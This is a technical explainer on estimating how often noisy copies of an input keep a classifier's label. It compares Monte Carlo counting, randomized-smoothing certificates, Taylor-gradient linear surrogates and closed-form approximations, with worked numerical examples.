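# Stein's lemma and local linear surrogates for smoothed classifiers: averaging noisy gradients to estimate robustness

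## How often a noisy input keeps its label

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed set of classes. Its robustness to random noise at one input is the probability that a noisy copy of that input gets the same label as the original. Researchers cannot compute this probability exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so they estimate it in three main ways. The first is to make many noisy copies and count how many keep the label. The other two replace the network with a linear model, for which a formula gives the probability. One of them builds the linear model from the network's behaviour at the clean input. The other fits it to the whole cloud of noisy inputs, and Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, shows that the fitted weights are the network's average gradient over the cloud.

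### Logits, margins and noise

An input x has d coordinates; for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072. A network with C classes turns x into C raw scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest logit. If t is the class predicted for the clean input, then for each other class i, the margin gᵢ(x) is the logit of class t minus the logit of class i. All C − 1 margins are positive at the clean input, and the label changes when any of them turns negative. The inputs at which gᵢ equals zero form the boundary between class t and class i. The gradient of a margin is the vector of its slopes, one per input coordinate, and it points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest.

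The noise is isotropic Gaussian, so every direction is equally likely. Each coordinate of the input receives an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. The vector ε of these numbers is called a noise draw. When the input dimension d is high, nearly every draw has a length close to σ√d.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define average-case robustness as the probability that x + ε receives the label t, or in terms of margins:

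p(x) = P( gᵢ(x + ε) > 0 for every i ≠ t ).

The quantity is older than this name. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) defines it the same way for any additive noise, and more recent work calls it probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes it as the long-run share of independently perturbed copies that keep their label. The definitions differ in which label they use for comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare the noisy prediction with the true label, whereas Han and colleagues compare it with the label the model gives to the clean input. An image that the network misclassifies in the same way under nearly all perturbations therefore scores near 1 on Han and colleagues' definition and near 0 on the one in *PRBench*.

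Adversarial robustness is instead a yes-or-no property. An input x has it if every input within a fixed distance gets the same label as x. Han and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with two hypothetical inputs, one with 99% of its neighbourhood correctly classified and the other with 1%. Neither is adversarially robust, though random noise would almost never change the label of the first and would nearly always change the label of the second. If the noise stays inside a ball, adversarial robustness reduces to whether p(x) equals 1. This does not hold for Gaussian noise, which can reach any point, so p(x) equals 1 only for a classifier that gives the same label to almost every possible input.

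Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 trained models and found that training on worst-case inputs usually improved robustness to random noise as well, often by more than methods designed for random noise did. The methods designed for random noise did not make models robust to worst-case inputs, but they kept more accuracy on clean inputs.

The value of p(x) also depends on the choice of noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) treats the case in which the distribution of disturbances in deployment is unknown. The derivations below depend on isotropic Gaussian noise, which is convenient, but a p(x) of 0.98 under this noise does not measure robustness to blur, glare or a rotated camera.

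### Two operations that share the name "smoothing"

Much of the literature on noisy inputs speaks of smoothing a model, and the word covers two operations that can give opposite answers.

The smoothed margin at x is the mean of gᵢ(x + ε) over the noise, and is itself a function of x. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) identifies this kind of averaging as the Weierstrass transform, which turns even a jagged function into a smooth one. For noise level 1 and any function with values between 0 and 1, the slope of the averaged function never exceeds √(2/π), about 0.80. This bound applies to probabilities but not to margins, which have no upper limit.

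The second operation takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as the function that returns whichever label the original classifier gives most often to x + ε. The size of the margins no longer matters, so a noisy copy that barely belongs to class t counts as much as one deep inside it. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) calls the vote "hard smoothing" and the averaging of scores "soft smoothing". Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use an intermediate version that passes the logits through a function before averaging. If the function is softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, the result is an average probability, and if it puts all the weight on the top class, the result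 is the vote.

The majority vote over noisy inputs and the sign of the average margin can disagree. Suppose a two-class model has a margin of +1 on nine noise draws out of ten and −20 on the tenth. The original label wins the vote nine to one, but the smoothed margin is 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1, which favours the other class. Average-case robustness is the vote share, so here it is 0.9 even though the average margin is negative.

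The majority vote over noisy inputs can also differ from the label of the clean input. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier that gives one label to a short interval around zero and a second label to everything outside it. If the interval has half-width 0.613 and the noise level is 1, the noisy input at x = 0 keeps its label with probability 0.46, so the smoothed classifier returns the second label there and everywhere else. Average-case robustness therefore equals the smoothed classifier's winning vote share only where the base and smoothed classifiers agree on x.

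The distinction matters for the third approach. Han and colleagues describe its construction as a randomized smooth model and cite Cohen and colleagues, but their formula averages margins instead of counting labels as Cohen and colleagues do.

### The exact answer for two classes

With two classes there is one margin. If the model is linear, the margin under noise is

g(x + ε) = b + w·ε,

where b is the margin at the clean input and w is the weight vector. The product w·ε is a sum of d independent normal variables, one per coordinate, and the j-th has variance wⱼ²σ². The sum is therefore normal, with mean 0 and variance σ²‖w‖². The label stays the same when w·ε > −b. Dividing both sides by σ‖w‖ leaves a standard normal variable that has to exceed −b/(σ‖w‖), and by symmetry the probability of that is

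p(x) = Φ( b / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A margin of 2, a weight vector of length 4 and a noise level of 0.25 give Φ(2), or 0.977.

The ratio b/‖w‖ is the distance from x to the boundary, so p(x) depends only on that distance divided by the noise level σ. It does not depend on the dimension d, because only the noise component along w can move the input towards the boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies this to images. A linear model that errs on 1% of noise draws at σ = 0.1 has its boundary at a distance of 0.23, while a typical noise draw in 3,072 dimensions has length 5.54. The model therefore classifies 99% of random draws correctly, but a chosen disturbance less than a twentieth as long as a typical draw can change its label. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform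 ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the general pattern for linear classifiers, which is that the length of isotropic Gaussian noise needed to change the label with a given small probability is of the order of √d times the distance to the boundary.

For a two-class linear model, neither kind of smoothing changes the prediction. The average of b + w·ε is b, since the noise has mean zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote goes to the class on x's side of the boundary, because more than half the mass of a Gaussian centred at x lies on that side.

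### More classes, and why pairwise probabilities miscount

With C classes there are C − 1 linear margins bᵢ + wᵢ·ε, and the input keeps its label only if all of them stay positive. Each margin stays positive with probability Φ(zᵢ), where zᵢ = bᵢ/(σ‖wᵢ‖) is the standardised margin. These probabilities are difficult to combine because the same noise draw affects every margin.

Lemma 1 of Han and colleagues gives the exact combination. Divide each noise term wᵢ·ε by σ‖wᵢ‖, and call the result rᵢ. Every rᵢ is standard normal, and the correlation between rᵢ and rⱼ is

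wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Since the rᵢ are jointly normal with mean zero, flipping all their signs leaves their distribution unchanged, and so

p(x) = P( r₁ < z₁, r₂ < z₂, … for all C − 1 margins ).

This is a multivariate normal distribution function whose covariance matrix records the angles between the boundaries. (The published proof prints a union sign over the margins where it needs an intersection. The formula itself is the one for the intersection.)

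An example with three classes shows why the angles between the boundaries matter. Let both standardised margins equal 1, so that a noise draw crosses each boundary with probability 1 − Φ(1) = 0.159. Adding the two crossing probabilities gives 0.317, and hence a robustness of 0.683. This sum counts twice every draw that crosses both boundaries, so we add the probability of crossing both, which depends on the angle between them, back to the robustness.

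| Correlation of the two margins | Probability of crossing both boundaries | Probability of keeping the label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (boundaries on opposite sides of x) | 0 | 0.683 |
| 0 (orthogonal boundaries) | 0.025 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.745 |
| 1 (coinciding boundaries) | 0.159 | 0.841 |

Multiplying the pairwise probabilities gives 0.841² = 0.708 for every angle between the boundaries. This is correct when the boundaries are orthogonal, too low when they face the same way, and too high when they face away from each other. Adding is correct only in the top row of the table.

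Real classifiers are unlikely to have orthogonal boundaries, because every margin contains the logit of the predicted class. Each margin's weight vector is the difference between the predicted class's weight vector and another class's. Even if the weight vectors of the individual logits were all orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between any two margins' weight vectors would be 0.5. Han and colleagues report that the covariance matrix is strongly non-diagonal in practice.

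The error grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, all nine standardised margins at 1 and every correlation at 0.5, the exact probability is about 0.48. Multiplying the nine separate probabilities of keeping the label gives 0.21, and subtracting the sum of the nine failure probabilities from 1 gives −0.43, which is not a valid probability.

With a third class, the two kinds of smoothing can also disagree. Suppose class t wins only in a thin slab between two parallel boundaries, with x in the middle and both standardised margins at 0.1. Averaging doesn't change the margins, because they are linear, so this kind of smoothing still predicts t. But a noisy input stays in the slab with probability only 0.08, and each of the other two classes gets 46% of the votes.

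The multivariate normal cumulative distribution function has no closed form in general. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) avoids using it to compute the probability that one of many Gaussian scores is the largest, and trains on pairwise comparisons instead. Han and colleagues evaluate the function numerically by sampling in C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes. For ten classes of small colour images, this means sampling in 9 dimensions instead of the input's 3,072, with no further runs of the network.

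Han and colleagues also offer a closed-form substitute, 1/(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)), which ignores the angles. It can be too low. In the three-class case above it gives 0.576, lower than any value in the table, and with both standardised margins at 3 it gives 0.909, where the exact value exceeds 0.997. They found it close to the exact function for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, at a noise level of 0.05. Presumably most of those images lay many noise levels from every boundary, where both expressions are near 1.

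### Other kinds of noise

The formula extends to Gaussian noise with a general covariance matrix Σ, which allows coordinates to have different variances or be correlated. The variance of wᵢ·ε becomes wᵢᵀΣwᵢ, the correlations change accordingly, and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

For noise that is not Gaussian, Han and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem. If the coordinates of the noise are independent and no small group of them dominates the sum w·ε, the sum is close to normal in high dimensions even when its terms are not. The second condition depends on the classifier as well as the noise. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a weight vector of the form (1, 0, …, 0), where only one coordinate of the input counts, so nothing averages out. With uniform noise and a standardised margin of 1, the label then stays the same with probability 0.789, instead of the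 0.841 for Gaussian noise. With a standardised margin of 2 it always stays the same, because uniform noise is never that large. The normal approximation is presumably safer for a network that relies on most of an image than for one that relies on a few pixels.

### From linear models to networks

A network's margins are not linear, so to use the formula, one has to replace each margin near x with a linear surrogate, b + w·ε, and accept the resulting error.

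There is some evidence that treating the decision boundary as flat is reasonable. For several image classifiers, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of each test image's noisy copies were misclassified, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest misclassified input. For most images, the noise level and the distance to that input were related roughly as they would be for a flat boundary. The model trained on worst-case inputs deviated most, with errors further away than the linear formula predicts. Individual images can fit the formula much less well. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle, which for a flat boundary implies an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, and an attack allowed to end in any class found another at 0.024.

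Even where a flat boundary is a fair description, there are many linear functions to choose from. One can compute b and w from the network at x or by averaging over the noise. On a curved margin, the two methods give different offsets and weights, and therefore different probabilities, so we must decide which linear model, if any, should stand in for the network.

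## The case for counting noisy predictions

One way to avoid choosing a linear model is to do without one. The counting estimate, also known as the Monte Carlo estimate, does so in four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean input x and record the predicted class t.
2. Generate M independent noise draws ε₁, …, ε_M at noise level σ.
3. Run the network on each noisy input x + εⱼ and record the predicted class.
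4. Count the noisy inputs that received class t, and divide by M.

Each noisy input keeps its label with probability p(x), so the expected share of the M noisy inputs that keep their label is exactly p(x), for any network and any M. The counting estimate is therefore unbiased, and its error comes only from chance and shrinks as M grows. If the margin is curved, a linear surrogate generally gives a wrong probability, and extra computation does not remove the error.

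Counting also assumes very little. It uses only predicted labels, not gradients or linear margins, so it works on a model that outsiders can query but not inspect. It does not require the angles between boundaries, which complicate the linear formula for several classes, because a noisy input that crosses two boundaries still counts as one changed label. The noise can be Gaussian or any other disturbance that a program can generate at random, including blur or rotation. The M runs are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

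### How large the error is

Each noise draw contributes 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of M independent draws has a variance M times smaller, so the standard error of the counting estimate is

√( p(1 − p) / M ).

The number of network runs needed for a given precision does not depend on the input dimension d, although each run takes more computation on a larger image.

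| True robustness p | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0016 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

Han and colleagues call counting inefficient, especially for high-dimensional inputs, though they note that its error does not depend on dimension. They report that for small convolutional networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the estimate takes about 10,000 draws per image to converge. The number needed depends on how much error is acceptable, because an average of random draws never fully converges. To get within e of the true value p 95% of the time, counting needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e² draws. In the worst case, p = 0.5, keeping the error within one percentage point takes 9,604 draws, close to Han and colleagues' figure. At p = 0.9, the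 same precision takes about 3,460 draws, while allowing an error of two percentage points reduces that to about 860, and five to about 140.

Ten thousand draws is therefore a sensible number for a reference value, and Han and colleagues use that many when they measure the errors of their linear estimators. Fewer draws are enough to distinguish an image with a robustness of 0.6 from one with 0.9. Averages over many images need even fewer draws per image, because the chance errors partly cancel. With ten draws per image, the standard error from the noise is at most 0.005 for the mean robustness of a class with 1,000 test images.

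Counting is weakest when failures are rare. Suppose noise changes one image's predicted label on one draw in 1,000 and another's on one in 10,000. With 1,000 draws, the first image shows no failures 37% of the time and the second 90% of the time, so both often receive a robustness estimate of exactly 1. Estimating the failure probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 draws for the first image and a million for the second. Cohen and colleagues mention a more efficient technique for estimating robustness to noise, by Webb and colleagues (2019), but did not use it because it appeared to lack formal guarantees. A count also gives little information about where the boundaries lie, which is one reason Han and colleagues prefer a formula.

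### A lower bound that holds for any number of draws

If all 100 noisy inputs keep the label, the estimate is 1 and the standard error formula gives zero, which understates the uncertainty. The Clopper–Pearson bound (1934) avoids this problem by using the exact distribution of the count.

Suppose k of the M noisy inputs keep the label. For any candidate value of p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of a count of k or more, which is very low if the candidate is small. The lower bound is the value of p at which this probability equals α, the accepted error rate, usually 0.001. For any classifier and any M, the bound exceeds the true p in at most a fraction α of repeated runs.

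When all M draws keep the label, the lower bound on p is α^(1/M), the value at which the probability of this outcome, pᴹ, equals α. With 100 draws and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933 if every draw keeps the label and 0.775 if 90 do.

The bound is somewhat cautious. As Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, with 100 draws it can never exceed 0.933, so for any input whose true p is higher, its error rate is 0 instead of the permitted 0.001. He adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the calculation, which makes the error rate exactly α for every p, and proves that no other valid interval excludes wrong values more often. The gain is modest, with the lower bound rising from 0.933 to 0.940 when all 100 draws agree and the random number is 0.5.

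### From a vote share to a certified radius

Researchers in adversarial robustness count noisy predictions for a different purpose. They want a distance within which no change to the input, however cleverly chosen, can alter the label. Cohen and colleagues showed that a vote share provides such a distance for the smoothed classifier, the majority vote over noisy inputs. If class t wins with a share p above one half, the smoothed classifier returns t everywhere within

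R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This distance is the certified radius.

The proof is a worst-case argument. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a vector δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by δ. Among all classifiers that assign class t to a share p of the original cloud, the one that assigns t to the smallest share of the shifted cloud is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), so every classifier with the same p still assigns t to more than half of the shifted cloud as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

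The radius comes from solving the linear formula p = Φ(distance/σ) for the distance. Here the linear model is the worst case rather than an approximation, so the result holds for any network. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Since nobody knows p exactly, their procedure replaces it with a lower bound. It uses 100 draws to guess which class wins the vote, then 100,000 new ones to compute the Clopper–Pearson bound for that class. Reusing the first draws would tend to overstate the winner's share. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a false certificate. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. As Cullen and colleagues stress, it does not show that the label is correct or that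 nobody has already tampered with the input.

### Why certificates push the number of draws up

The table gives the lower bound and the radius at 99.9% confidence, first for an input that keeps its label on every draw and then for one that keeps it on 90% of draws.

| Noise draws | Bound, all keep label | Radius | Bound, 90% keep label | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.775 | 0.76σ |
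| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.867 | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.890 | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.897 | 1.26σ |

If the true share is 0.9, the radius cannot exceed 1.28σ, and 10,000 draws already give 96% of that. An input that always keeps its label has no such limit, and the number of draws alone determines its radius. For such an input, going from 10,000 to 100,000 draws raises the lower bound on p by only 0.0006, which would hardly matter to someone who wanted to know the robustness itself, but it adds 0.6σ to the radius. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 draws (Cohen and colleagues' text gives roughly 100,000), and 5σ takes about 24 million.

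Inputs of this kind are common. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, plotted the winning shares for several published smoothed classifiers and found that most were close to 1.

Cohen and colleagues report that certifying one image with 100,000 draws on a graphics card of the time took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate from this in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images would take more than 1,500 hours on one such card. Cohen and colleagues needed that many draws to certify large radii. Estimating robustness with an error of one percentage point needs at most a tenth as many, though Han and colleagues cite the 100,000 draws as evidence that average-case robustness takes a lot of computation.

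The time per draw also depends on the implementation. Han and colleagues took about 24 seconds to make 10,000 draws per CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card, or 2.4 milliseconds per draw. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 milliseconds per draw. The networks and cards were different, but a sixteenfold gap suggests that Han and colleagues ran fewer noisy inputs at a time than the card could handle.

### Using fewer draws

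Finding which label wins the vote, without measuring its margin, usually takes only a small number of draws. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 draws. It abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened for 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

The simplest way to certify with fewer draws is to accept a smaller radius at the same confidence. Seferis and colleagues measured the average radius of Cohen and colleagues' models with different numbers of draws. On CIFAR-10, cutting the draws from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19%, depending on the noise level, and cutting them to 100 reduced it by 45% to 49%. On ImageNet, the same cuts reduced it by 18% to 30% and by 51% to 56%. The hundredfold reduction in their title therefore shrinks the radius by about half, though the smaller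 radius is still a valid certificate.

Voráček asks whether one needs to fix the number of draws in advance. Often one only needs to know whether an input is robust at a given radius r, which means deciding whether p is above or below Φ(r/σ). When p is far from that threshold, a small sample is enough. For example, if the true share is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, 1,000 draws give the wrong answer with a probability of about 2 in a billion.

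One cannot recompute a Clopper–Pearson bound after every draw and stop when it crosses the threshold, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that all contain the true p with probability 1 − α, however long sampling continues. One of his constructions recomputes the interval only when the number of draws has doubled, and divides the permitted error probability α among the checks. In another, a gambler bets on whether each noisy input will keep its label, at odds that would be fair if p had a certain value. If p does have that value, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α, so one can rule the value out once the money has grown that much.

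On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting method needed an average of 531 draws to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, 2,169 at radius 1.25 and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues (2022), which tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976, 3,593 and 4,623 draws at the same radii. All of these averages are far below 100,000, but they depend on the model. After Voráček retrained the network in the same way, the betting method needed 2,206 draws at radius 0.5, about four times as many as before.

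Adaptive stopping saves few draws when the goal is to estimate p instead of answering a yes-or-no question. The betting method took about 21,000 draws on average to narrow the interval for p to a width of 0.03 at 99.9% confidence, and about 200,000 for a width of 0.01. Average-case robustness is also a value to be estimated, so adaptive stopping helps less with it than with a yes-or-no question about a single radius.

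Other schemes choose the number of draws separately for each input. Voráček describes one by Chen and colleagues (2022) that roughly estimates p, then takes enough draws to keep the expected loss of radius below a set limit. He considers this a heuristic and points out that a confidence sequence can achieve the same goal with a guarantee, by stopping when the interval is narrow enough.

Park and colleagues found smaller savings in a more recent comparison, which tested their own versions of input-specific budgets and early stopping on CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 10,000 draws. The methods used 5,883 and 7,281 draws per image on average, savings of 41% and 27%. The settings allowed little loss of precision before sampling stopped, but Park and colleagues also accepted an error rate of 0.25, far higher than the usual 0.001. They propose training a second network to predict the vote shares, so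 that a new image needs no noise draws.

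## The case for one gradient at the clean input

The linear formula requires an offset and a weight vector for each margin, and getting them at x itself takes the least computation. The single-point estimate, which Han and colleagues call the Taylor estimator, uses the value and gradient of every margin at the clean input, without any noisy copies.

### Deriving and computing the estimate

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a smooth function near a point with the linear function that has the same value and slope there. For the margin between the predicted class t and class i, it gives

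gᵢ(x + ε) ≈ gᵢ(x) + ∇gᵢ(x)·ε,

where ∇gᵢ(x) is the gradient of the margin at x. The surrogate's offset is therefore gᵢ(x) and its weight vector is ∇gᵢ(x). Inserting both into the linear formula gives the standardised margin

zᵢ = gᵢ(x) / (σ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖).

With two classes, the estimate is Φ(z). With more, it is the multivariate normal distribution function at the zᵢ, with the cosines between the gradients as correlations. The computation has five steps:

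1. Run the network on x and record the logits and the predicted class t.
2. Run one backward pass for each class. A backward pass works back through the layers from a single logit to find its slope in every input coordinate.
3. Subtract each other class's gradient from that of class t to get the C − 1 margin gradients.
4. Divide each margin by σ times the length of its gradient, and compute the cosine between every pair of gradients.
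5. Evaluate the normal distribution function at the resulting zᵢ.

The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of classes. Han and colleagues say a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. At that ratio, the estimate takes as much computation as about 21 forward passes for ten classes and about 2,000 for a thousand, which would be enough to run the classifier on 2,000 noise draws. Leaving out classes with very low logits avoids most of this work. It can only raise the estimate, because it removes boundaries that the noise could cross.

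### What one gradient buys

The single-point estimate is fast with ten classes. Han and colleagues computed it for 50 CIFAR-10 images in 2 seconds on a graphics card, while a count with 10,000 draws per image took almost 20 minutes. Most of that gap came from running the noisy copies one at a time. In batches, the count took 35 seconds and the single-point estimate took less than one, which matches the 35-fold speed-up they report. A batched count with only 100 draws per image took about a second, so a rough count takes little more time than the single-point estimate.

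The estimate is also exactly repeatable when there are two classes. With more classes, the last digits can vary between runs because the usual software evaluates the normal distribution function by sampling.

The same gradients can be used at every noise level, because the correlations do not depend on σ and the standardised margins are inversely proportional to it. One can therefore draw the whole curve of robustness against noise without running the network again, whereas estimating robustness by counting outcomes on noisy inputs requires new draws for each noise level. One can also solve for the noise level that gives a chosen robustness. For example, with two classes, a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, the boundary of the linear model is 0.5 away, and the estimate is 99% at σ = 0.5/2.33 = 0.21. One can also use the standardised margins to identify which rival class the noise is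 most likely to produce.

If the network is linear, the surrogate is the network itself, so the estimate is exact at every noise level σ. Han and colleagues confirmed this on linear classifiers for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. For a smooth curved margin, the terms that the expansion omits grow as σ², while the linear term grows as σ, so halving σ halves the relative size of the omitted terms.

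The estimate becomes correct as σ shrinks, but this is only weak evidence in its favor, because for any input not on a boundary, the true robustness and the estimate both tend to 1, even if the estimate uses the wrong gradient. The probability of failure is a harder test. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance 0.4 from x, but the margin's slope changes along the way, so that the margin divided by its slope at x is 0.5. At σ = 0.2, noise changes the label on 2.3% of draws, and the estimate is 0.6%. At σ = 0.1, the true figure is about 3 in 100,000 and the estimate is about 3 in 10 million. Halving the noise reduces the error in the robustness from 0.017 to 0.00003, but the estimated failure probability goes from about 4 times too low to 110 times too low.

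A formula would be most useful for rare failures, because measuring their rate by counting takes many draws. For a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, it takes over 3 million draws to get a standard error of 10% of the rate. The single-point estimate is immediate, but it may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Training can make the linear surrogate more accurate. Han and colleagues penalised the squared length of the gradient during training, and found that as the penalty grew, estimates from a linear surrogate stayed accurate up to higher noise levels. They attribute this to a result from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), that training for robustness makes networks more nearly linear around each input. The main comparison used the averaged estimate, but the explanation also applies to a single gradient at the clean input. Shorter gradients also raise the standardised margins, so part of the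 improvement may come from more images having a robustness near 1, where every estimator does well. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 85%.

### The same formula in structural engineering

Structural engineers face a similar problem. A beam fails when the load exceeds its strength, and both are uncertain. The mean-value first-order method, which engineers usually credit to Cornell (1969), starts from a function g that is positive while the beam holds. It expands g to first order at the average load and strength, then divides g's value there by the standard deviation of the expansion. With Gaussian noise centred on x and a margin in place of g, this ratio is the standardised margin zᵢ.

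The method's weakness is that its estimate depends on how one writes g. The earlier linear two-class model, with a margin of 2, a weight vector of length 4 and a noise level of 0.25, has an exact robustness of 0.977. If we measure the margin as the difference between the two class probabilities instead of the two logits, the boundary and all the labels stay the same, but the margin at x becomes 0.762 and its gradient has length 0.840. The standardised margin is then 0.762/(0.25 × 0.840) = 3.63, and the estimate is 0.9999. The estimated failure probability is about 160 times too low, even though the model's logits are linear in the input.

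Hasofer and Lind (1974) removed this dependence by rescaling the variables to standard normal ones and expanding at the boundary point nearest to the mean, instead of at the mean. Gaussian density falls with distance from the mean, so this is also the most probable point of failure. Because g is zero on the boundary, any smooth rewriting of g that keeps the same boundary and a nonzero slope there only multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which cancels when the distance is computed. With this method, both versions of the margin above give a distance of 0.5 and a robustness of 0.977. It also gives the correct distance of 0.4 in the earlier example of a margin that bends.

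For a neural network, finding that point requires an adversarial attack, which searches for the nearest input with a different label. The search takes many forward and backward passes and may miss the nearest point. Even if it succeeds, the nearest error may lie in a narrow region that random noise rarely hits, and treating the boundary as flat there greatly underestimates robustness. The single-point estimate needs no search because it uses the gradient at x, but it is sensitive to the scale of the scores. Logits are safer than class probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1.

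### Linear bounds for two classes

We cannot tell from the expansion at x whether the estimate is too high or too low. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by bounding the margin for each rival class from below and above with two linear functions, which hold for every input in a ball around x. It takes both functions from existing certification methods, which pass linear bounds through the network layer by layer.

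The margin is positive whenever the lower function is, so the probability that the lower function is positive is a lower bound on the probability that the margin is. The upper function gives an upper bound in the same way. Each function is linear, so for Gaussian noise each bound has the form Φ(offset/(σ × weight length)). Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness for Multi-Class Classification*, an earlier version of their paper, credit Weng and colleagues with the two-class formula and present their own as its extension to more classes. One can also combine the two-class bounds by adding the failure probabilities. If the lower bound is 99.99% against each of nine rival classes, the label stays the same with a probability of at least 99.91%.

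Weng and colleagues mainly tested noise with a fixed maximum size per pixel. For a two-layer network on MNIST, the worst-case method guaranteed the label up to a maximum of 0.032, and accepting a 0.01% chance of failure raised this to 0.056, a gain of 76%. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, the gain was only 11%, from 0.00189 to 0.00209, and accepting a 95% chance of failure would have raised the maximum only to 0.00210. The main obstacle in the deeper network is therefore the looseness of the linear bounds, which does not depend on the required probability.

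The bounds are less secure for Gaussian noise, because the noise can leave the ball in which they hold. Weng and colleagues use the three-sigma rule to limit the standard deviation so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside. With a standard deviation of one third of the permitted range, a single pixel stays within range on 99.7% of draws, but all 784 pixels of an MNIST image do so together on only about 12% of draws (0.9973⁷⁸⁴). Under this rule, the Gaussian bounds are therefore approximate and not guaranteed to hold.

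### A closed-form shortcut

With many classes, the multivariate normal distribution function is slow to evaluate. The usual sampling routines also do not compute its derivatives, which are needed to train a network to increase its estimated robustness. Han and colleagues avoid both problems with a closed-form substitute, 1/(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)), which they call the multivariate sigmoid.

The derivation has three steps. If the boundaries are orthogonal, the normal distribution function is the product of the separate probabilities Φ(zᵢ). Each Φ(zᵢ) is then replaced by the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−zᵢ)), which has a similar shape. Multiplying out the denominators gives 1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ) plus products of two or more exponentials, and these products are dropped because they are tiny when all the margins are large.

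The second step causes most of the error. At standardised margins of (1, 1), the exact value for orthogonal boundaries is 0.708. Replacing Φ(1) with the sigmoid of 1, which is 0.731, lowers the product to 0.534, and dropping the last term raises it to 0.576. The sigmoid rises more gradually than Φ, so the usual remedy is to multiply z by 1.702 before applying the sigmoid. The shortcut then gives 1/(1 + 2 exp(−1.702)) = 0.733.

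| Both standardised margins | Exact, orthogonal boundaries | Exact, correlation 0.5 | Shortcut as printed | Shortcut with 1.702 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.745 | 0.576 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.787 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.909 | 0.988 |

Rescaling removes most of the error except in the tail. With both margins at 3, the rescaled shortcut gives a failure probability of 1.2%, while the true value is about 0.3%. With nine equal margins, the printed version exceeds 0.99 only when the standardised margins are above about 6.8.

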